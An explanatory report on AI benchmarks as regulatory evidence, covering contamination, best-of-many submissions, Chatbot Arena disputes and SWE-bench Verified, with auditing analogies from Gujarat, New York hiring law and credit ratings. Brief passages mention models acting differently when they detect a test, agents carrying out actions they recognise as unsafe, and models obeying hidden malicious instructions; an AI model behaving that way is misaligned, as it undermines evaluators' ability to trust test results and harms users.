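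The link with capability can also depend on how the benchmark calculates its score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which has a model read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe correlated at only 0.16. Just over half the records are unsafe, so even a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

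Low capability can also look like safety. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, but the worst record of recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. The small model's score may therefore reflect caution or a lack of skill.

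Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, there seemed to be a clear trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 it vanished (0.02). Ren and colleagues' correlations rest on a few dozen models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold today. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety and capability only partly improve together, and that safety training reduces some weaknesses more than greater capability would. Some safety tests therefore do measure the effects of safety work, but someone has to check which ones, because you can't tell from a test's name.

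### From a model's score to a working product

Even a valid test with good coverage measures the model only under test conditions, which differ from those inside company B's hiring tool.

Emmerson and colleagues tried to measure part of this difference. They took harmful requests from the benchmarks and placed them in simulated workplaces, with a system prompt, invented documents and some pressure to finish the task. On a scale where 100 is safest, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 69 when the requests were only reworded and 52 in the simulated workplaces. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 79 to 88. An assessor therefore can't allow for real use by subtracting a fixed number of points from a benchmark score.

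Averages hide another difference that matters in use. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both averaged about 72. When the researchers counted only each model's worst response to each item, Llama fell to 36 and Qwen to 49. Any model does worse by this measure, but an attacker who can try five wordings cares about the worst response and not the average. (These are still simulations. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of the rewritten items kept the original harm.)

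The tools a product gives its model can affect safety more than the choice of model does. Suppose one model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document 2% of the time and runs an assistant that can transfer money without asking anyone. Another obeys them 8% of the time but only drafts emails that an employee reads before sending. The second product may well be safer, even though its model scores worse. Most benchmarks would miss this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, ignoring how much damage each failure would do.

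Benchmarks for agents come closer to testing real products, but they usually restrict what the agent can do. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 run in a sandbox, where the agent can't affect anything outside, and 26 restrict the agent's tools. These limits sensibly prevent tests from causing real harm, such as emptying a bank account, but they also remove much of what makes one product riskier than another. The review also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and carry it out anyway, so testing only whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour can make it look safer than it is.

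Users and safeguards can shift the result in either direction. A filter that blocks dangerous answers protects the product even if the underlying model is bad at refusing. A recruiter who can overrule B's ranking is a safeguard in principle, but if she accepts every ranking because she has 300 applications to get through, her decisions will reproduce the model's biases.

Even company A, whose duties concern the model itself, has to consider how the model will be used. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Code requires providers to identify risks from a model's capabilities and from how those capabilities are likely to appear in deployment. If company B rewrites the instructions in its hiring tool to favour candidates without career breaks, the tool may start to disadvantage mothers, but the published scores for A's model won't change.

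## How can public scores be gamed?

A provider can raise its model's public score without making the model better at what the test is meant to measure. It can train the model on the test questions, tune the answers to the marking method, enter many versions and publish only the best result, or enter a version that differs from the one it sells. Some of this happens by accident, and much of it doesn't break any rules.

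Compliance tools are easy to game because their makers publish the tests. COMPL-AI's code is open, so a company can run the whole suite on its own computers as often as it likes before anyone else sees a score.

### Training on the questions

Developers train language models on text copied from the web, where many benchmarks are also published, so test items can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens. Developers may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may train the model on exercises that resemble the test. Some deliberately include the test items to rank higher on a leaderboard.

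Suppose a model can answer 70% of a test's questions on its own and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It gets full marks on that fifth and 70% on the rest, so it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. It would lose the six extra points on new questions.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts three things as contamination: exact copies of test items, rewordings with the same meaning, and other items from the same source. The last is a strict standard, since students are allowed to prepare for exams with past papers. If A trains its model on thousands of attacks from the password game that COMPL-AI used in 2024, the model may really become harder to trick. But it may learn to resist only the kinds of tricks those players invented, and its score would then overstate its resistance to other attacks.

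Contamination is hard to detect from outside. Researchers can ask a model to recite a test item, or hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and see whether the model can fill it in. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that some commercial models could do this. It also cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method works consistently across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. Finding no contamination therefore doesn't prove that there was none. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found suspicious gains in many models but to very different degrees, so two models with similar scores may not deserve the same trust.

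Easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, which specialists often write in controlled settings. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that much of the information a regulator can still get from an old benchmark comes from the few hard questions that haven't leaked. But a score based on a few questions depends heavily on luck.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and its fix has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and filtered out the faulty ones. Developers soon reported scores on it whenever they launched a leading model.

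In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

Many of the problems in SWE-bench Verified turned out to be faulty. OpenAI audited 138 that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. Most often, the hidden tests required a particular detail, such as the name of a function, that wasn't in the problem description. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

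The other reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized, using 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the human engineers' fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one problem from the problem's ID alone.

The faults make the contamination worse, because a model can't work out an arbitrary function name from a description that omits it but can reproduce the name if it was in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a certain parameter, and the model's reasoning mentioned roughly when the real project had added it. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much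 of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found the same kind of fault in another coding benchmark. Parts of tasks that depended on an unstated name or file path failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts that did not depend on one. Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking but shifted some scores. The fault is therefore less of a problem for a leaderboard than for a legal pass mark, which would depend on the score itself.

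Models can also find the answers during a test. To prevent this, Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes the later history of each project, which contains the human engineers' solution.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but reported in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use, but it published examples of the recited fixes next to the originals, so readers can compare them. If a law had made SWE-bench Verified an official test in 2024, legislators would have needed a replacement after 18 months, and later a second one.

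### Tuning answers to the marking

A provider that knows which answer format a test expects can train its model to use it, while a competitor's model loses points for correct answers in another format. In April 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis removed an unfair penalty of this kind when it began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Meta's models hadn't changed, but Llama 4 Scout's score on the company's index rose from 36 to 43, and the larger Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

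Tuning is even easier when the judge favors certain kinds of answers. Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and these judges tend to rate longer answers higher. *Why machines will still not rule the world* reports that they also give higher ratings to answers with citations and neat formatting, whether or not the content is right. Human judges have similar biases.

The best-known test with human judges is Chatbot Arena, a website that started in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over a rival wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a 10-point lead gives it about 51%.

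Visitors keep writing new prompts, so a provider can't simply memorise the questions, but it can learn what visitors ask and what they like. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by training versions of a model on the same amount of data but varying how much of it came from the arena. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks.

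Arena reasonably objects that the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the arena, but a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the two benchmarks.

Providers also have unequal amounts of arena data to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) received a combined 29.7%.

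An operator can limit the benefit of tuning by adjusting scores for length and formatting, which Arena calls style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two other distortions, found in May 2026 in votes from one part of the site: visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena now corrects for both. An operator can make such corrections only for features that somebody has thought to measure.

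### Picking the best of many attempts

Suppose a regulator sets a pass mark of 80% on a test of 400 questions. A model that would get 78% right on an endless supply of such questions ought to fail. But with only 400, its score depends partly on which questions come up. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this effect, is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 400), or about 2.07 percentage points. The pass mark is just under one standard error above the model's true score, so by the normal approximation the model passes about 17% of the time.

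If A makes ten attempts and reports the best one, it fails only if all ten fail. Its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − 0.167)¹⁰, or about 84%.

| Attempts | Chance of passing with 400 questions | Chance of passing with 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 84% | 1.1% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, as they would be if each used a fresh set of questions. If all ten use the same questions and the model always gives the same answers, the chance stays at 17%. With ten slightly different versions of a model, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because the versions would share most of their strengths and weaknesses. But some versions might suit the test better than others, and A could choose one of those.

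### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues found that providers were doing something similar on Chatbot Arena. They examined 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The site let providers test unreleased versions of their models under invented names and keep the results private. In samples of votes from January to March 2025, the team identified 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. (Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.)

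To see what a provider could gain, the team entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models from other companies or labs in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a provider that publishes its best result profits from exactly this noise. If each score has a margin of about ±21 points, as in the experiment, the best of ten identical copies will on average come out about 16 points too high. (This assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed.)

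The two sides disagree widely about the total gain. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but they report the results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

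Arena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't remove the advantage of trying 27 versions that really differ and releasing the one visitors like best. Arena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help providers find their best model. That may be reasonable for a chatbot meant to please its users. In a legal test, the same practice would give A 27 chances to find a version that suits the questions, whether or not that version was any safer.

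Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says its policy had been public since March 2024 and any provider could test as many versions as the site had capacity for. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some providers knew about the option. Both could be right, because some providers, such as university labs, may not have noticed the public policy.

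### Testing one model and releasing another

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised Maverick's high score on the arena, where the model ranked second. Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version". Users soon noticed that the Maverick they could download gave different answers from the one on the arena.

The arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In them, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. With style control on, it fell from second place to fifth. The operators then tested the public version, which came 32nd. The Decoder cautions that the scores were close together and that some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic, so the drop of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality.

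The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and promised to update their rules, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting up the model, and denied that Meta had trained it on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted to the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports. This is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a provider can do this without training any model on the test questions.

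The difference was easy to expose because Meta had published Maverick's files, so the arena could run the public version itself. If A sells its model only through an API, an outsider can compare the answers of the tested and sold versions, but A can attribute a difference to a routine update.

Even if a company sells exactly the model it tested, the score can mislead, because models can behave differently when they detect a test. GPT-5.2's reasoning on one SWE-bench problem included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior". This shows that a model can predict a test, but not that GPT-5.2 acted differently as a result.

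### Arena's rules today

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes to the arena. The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, meets some of them.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | No, Arena shares private results only with the provider |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
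| Remove open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly, public models usually have equal chances of selection, with adjustments |
| List all removed models | Yes, for models retired from the main voting |

The last change matters because Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped receiving votes without announcement, while the official list named only 47.

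Arena has done more about tested models that differ from the released version. If a provider wants a score before its model is generally available, it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ or if the provider withdraws access within 30 days. Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let providers choose a system prompt for a public model's test, which could have made the tested model behave differently from the one customers get. The current text no longer mentions this option.

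Arena's rules for scores that may reflect luck now cover more models but are less precise. Under its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), a model's score was "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten versions. Since September 2025, every model that Arena tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until it receives "enough" new votes. In the May 2025 policy, Arena also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard so that anyone could recalculate it, but it now promises to publish only part of the data.

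Arena can also change a score after publishing it. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since 1 July, without giving a reason in its changelog. This may have been a sensible correction, but an authority relying on an arena score would need to know which votes it included.

### Why a legal pass mark would raise the stakes

Providers already have strong reasons to chase scores. Branford and Kraft (2026) describe in *The Benchmark Trap* how the labs with the best results get praise, downloads, citations and public trust, which pushes every lab to build systems that do well on benchmarks. They argue that harm can result even if each lab's behaviour is defensible on its own. For example, a lab that publishes the result of its only attempt looks worse than it is if its competitors all publish the best of ten.

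One of Branford and Kraft's examples is FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation, and the two organisations did not disclose this until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which did well on the test. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. Branford and Kraft think such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That goes too far without evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, though outsiders had no way to check.

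The AI Act sets no pass mark for benchmarks, so its benchmarking requirement doesn't currently determine whether a model may go on the market, although Branford and Kraft write that it does. If it did, developers would have a much stronger incentive to game scores. Going from 79% to 80% might move a developer up one place on a leaderboard, but with a pass mark of 80%, it would decide whether the developer could sell its product at all.

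Suppose A would lose €100 million in sales if it failed and had to delay the product. Nine extra attempts raise A's chance of passing from 17% to 84%, so they are worth about €67 million on average. Running the 3,600 extra questions costs almost nothing by comparison.

Legal stakes also bring penalties that a leaderboard lacks. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, for example, the Commission can fine a GPAI provider that gives it misleading information in response to a formal request. This might well deter A from submitting a different model, because a document or an employee could prove that it did so on purpose. It would deter contamination less, because A could plausibly say that it collected the questions unintentionally with other web data. Tuning a model's style or trying ten versions might not be misleading unless the rules forbid these practices or require A to disclose them.

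### What the remedies cost

Keeping questions secret prevents accidental contamination. OpenAI recommends that experts write questions privately, and that anyone who publishes a benchmark protect it with a password or include a canary string. A canary string is a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it.

But questions don't stay secret from a provider that runs the model on its own servers. Singh and colleagues note that such companies can collect every prompt the arena sends to their API. A question may be secret only the first time it is used, unless the provider agrees not to keep it. Signatories of the GPAI Code of Practice must agree to this when outside evaluators test their models. Testers could also avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but few providers of closed models would hand over the files.

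Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, just as they can't check the US government's classified benchmarks. OpenAI's engineers found 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems, the tests and the solutions. If A fails a secret test with a similar share of faulty questions, it can't show that the test was wrong. Rotating the questions is a reasonable compromise. The tester uses each set once and then publishes it, so outsiders can find mistakes afterwards and the next provider gets new questions. But somebody has to keep writing new questions and make sure that each set is as hard as the last. If one set is two points easier, A's 78% model will pass about half the time.

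If A is limited to three attempts instead of ten, its model still has a 42% chance of passing. Counting every attempt works better. Reporting the average of ten independent attempts would be equivalent to taking a single test of 4,000 questions, which A's model would pass about once in 900 tries. A limit on submissions also doesn't stop A from practising privately on a public test and submitting only when it expects to pass.

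A strict limit also hurts honest providers. A model with a true score of 82% deserves to pass but would fail a single 400-question test about 15% of the time. Its provider should be able to ask for another test, preferably a longer one whose result replaces the first.

A written promise like Arena's is an easy way to confirm that the tested version is the one on sale, but it depends on the provider's honesty. An assessor with access to the model's files can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and compare it with the hash of the version in use. For company B's hiring tool, the hash would have to cover B's instructions and filters as well as A's model. Legitimate updates would also change the hash, so somebody would have to decide which ones require a new test.

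Random retesting checks the product that customers get. An assessor can buy access through an ordinary account and run new questions without warning. If A's 78% model passed on the best of ten attempts, it has a 17% chance of passing again. But the honest developer's 82% model has a 15% chance of failing a retest, so one failure should lead to a longer test before anyone takes the product off the market.

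Retesting with new questions helps detect scores inflated by memorised answers, lucky attempts or swapped models. It does little to detect tuning to the marking method, unless the new test also uses a different format or different judges.

Readers need to be able to see the remedies a platform uses. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The operator would publish audit results, requirements that the tests assume but don't state, checks for leaked questions, and a second score on a cleaner part of the benchmark. If A wanted to use the score as legal evidence, the trail should also include the number of attempts, but that is hard to verify because only A knows how often it practised.

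## What happened when other regulators relied on private auditors and ratings?

When companies choose and pay their own auditors, regulators often receive reports that suit the companies. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in India, which also found that auditors became more honest once someone else chose and paid them. With New York City's law on hiring software, the problem was that outsiders couldn't tell which employers it applied to. American financial rules relied so heavily on private credit ratings that many institutions were exposed to the same mistakes. Official tests have failed too, so using a public authority doesn't guarantee a better result.

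### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the board every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

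In practice, neither the board nor the factories trusted the reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

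The researchers and the board tested a different system in a two-year trial of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants to use the new system, while the other 240 stayed with the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
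| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Rarely | Yes, for a random 20% of readings |
| Does accuracy affect the fee? | No | Yes, in the second year |

Engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, or back-checks, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. The colleges never audited these plants, so they had no business reason to favor them. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

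Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. According to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors found only 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually were.

The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

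Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on each other. For example, if auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and still take a bribe from the plant.

AI auditors will face almost the same incentive problem. Illinois will let an AI company hire its own auditor and replace it the following year, much as Gujarat's factories could. Certificates and limits on repeat business didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, which is a reason to doubt that a register will be enough to keep AI auditors honest.

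Back-checks are harder to apply to AI models. If two competent chemists sample the same chimney, they should get similar numbers, and a large difference suggests that one of them cut corners. But two honest evaluators could get very different scores from the same model because one is better at giving it the right tools. An AI back-check would have to examine how each evaluator ran the test, or less skilled evaluators would be punished as if they had lied.

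Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only three organisations could test A's model for biological risks, A could stay on good terms with all of them, so random assignment would achieve much less.

### New York's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to products like company B's hiring tool. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" have had to get a yearly independent audit for sex and race bias, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool.

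*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the main calculation with an example. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination (the four-fifths rule). But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

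For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The study can't show whether the remaining employers, about 95%, were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have used one but decided that the law didn't cover it, because the city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy identical software from B, and only one of them would need an audit. An employer might also have posted its audit on a page that the students didn't find, or sent its notices by email. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that have complied but can't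 tell whether the rest have broken the law.

Employers also had a financial reason not to publish an audit. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A published audit with a low impact ratio might help someone bring such a lawsuit. This may be part of why nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 would be tempted to decide that the law didn't cover its tool.

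Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116. This took hundreds of hours because the city had no central register and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

The audits were often incomplete, particularly where applicants hadn't given their sex or race. Suppose, in the example above, another 20 applicants left the question about sex blank and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many of the audited tools could have impact ratios below four-fifths.

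For tools that score applicants, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median. This is a poor measure of outcomes at an employer that interviews only the top 5%. The auditor also has a lot of freedom. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Access is especially difficult because most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditor can usually inspect the vendor's training data.

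The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency.

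The agency had received very few complaints, but it hadn't checked whether its complaints system worked, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. It also made little use of the technical experts in another city office. (Even if the hotline had worked, a rejected applicant would rarely know that a tool had ranked her, let alone that the law covered it.)

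The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, more staff and a bigger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list the hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

Company B could cause a similar problem in the EU by wrongly claiming the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but it would have to document its reasons. Local Law 144 has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

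The comparison is weaker for company A. A well-known developer can hardly deny that it has a model, and a duty based on computing power and revenue is harder to avoid than one based on how much a recruiter trusts a ranking.

### How credit ratings became part of the law

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA as the best grade. American regulators began writing ratings into their rules in the 1930s. By the 2000s, some banks, insurers, pension funds and other institutions had to hold assets with high ratings. Ratings also affected how much capital a bank needed to absorb losses. Orrick's *Section 939A* reports that when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, later searched its rules for references to ratings, it found most of them in its capital requirements.

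The companies that issued the debt paid for the ratings, and the agencies' revenue from issuers approached $5 billion in 2006, according to Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs*. An issuer whose security missed the required grade lost many potential buyers, so it had good reason to look for an agency that would give the grade. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concluded that the legal requirements had created pressure on the agencies to inflate ratings.

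Many of the inflated ratings were for mortgage-backed securities. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell rights to the repayments. Investors first in line for repayment would lose money only if a great many homeowners defaulted, and the agencies thought this so unlikely that they rated these investors' share AAA. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), each rated more than 10,000 residential mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. House prices then fell and defaults rose across the country. The Senate subcommittee found that, from July 2007, the two agencies downgraded the vast majority of their AAA mortgage ratings to junk, and the market for the securities collapsed.

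People disagree about how much of the crisis to blame on the ratings. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* quotes S&P as saying that its downgrades reflected the deterioration in the mortgages and didn't cause it. The official inquiry into the crisis called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". S&P is right that the mortgages would have lost money whatever their rating, but regulated institutions would probably have held fewer of the securities if the rules hadn't treated AAA-rated securities as safe.

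The main securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), could not properly check the ratings either. According to the subcommittee, a statute barred it from overseeing the substance and methods of the agencies' models. Like other regulators, the SEC still assumed that AAA securities would stay easy to sell. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, later admitted that "such reliance was mistaken."

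Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required every federal agency to review its rules and replace references to credit ratings with another standard of creditworthiness, as the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. The SEC adopted the last of its six sets of changes, *Removal of References to Credit Ratings From Regulation M* (2023), thirteen years after the Act. Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, said the change kept the agency from embedding a reliance on ratings in its rules, according to Dodd Frank Update.

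Removing the ratings created a new problem, because somebody still had to judge whether a debt was safe. Institutions that can't rely on an outside opinion have to rely more on their own, and they may profit from judging generously. Mollengarden refers to this self-reliance in the title of *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, while granting that section 939A looks like common sense at first. The SEC's 2023 rule uses credit risk models instead of ratings, and Commissioner Lizarraga (2023) said the agency had designed the new standard to minimise evasion and manipulation.

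Congress did much less about who pays the rating agencies. Issuers still paid them after Dodd-Frank (Insurance Journal, 2011). Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payment affects ratings. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to its business side. In the other, an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

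A public AI leaderboard today is like a credit rating that no law mentions. It may mislead people, but nobody has to use it. Suppose a law let hospitals buy only models with a COMPL-AI score of at least 0.8. Developers would have more reason to game the test, and any fault in it would affect every hospital at once. Other rules, contracts and insurance policies might then refer to the same score, and legislators could need years to remove it.

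The payment conflict is weaker for a leaderboard that takes no money from developers. But AI evaluators lack a record of catastrophes comparable to the default data that rating agencies had. The agencies could check their ratings of ordinary company bonds against decades of defaults, and they still got the newer mortgage securities badly wrong.

### Breast implants and diesel cars

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE marking. The German company TÜV Rheinland, acting as notified body, had approved its quality system. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

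The private auditor TÜV Rheinland visited the French breast implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It didn't test the implants or check PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little medical gel. In 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French inspectors found that PIP was using industrial silicone, and the authorities took the implants off the market. A French court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

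A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the court held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's newer Medical Devices Regulation requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

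PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, so even an official procedure had the conflict of interest. The more immediate problem was that the assessor examined a description of the product while patients received something else. Company C could do the same with its medical software by showing the notified body one model and installing another. An assessor can check software more easily than silicone, by comparing cryptographic hashes in seconds, but the company can also change software more easily after the visit.

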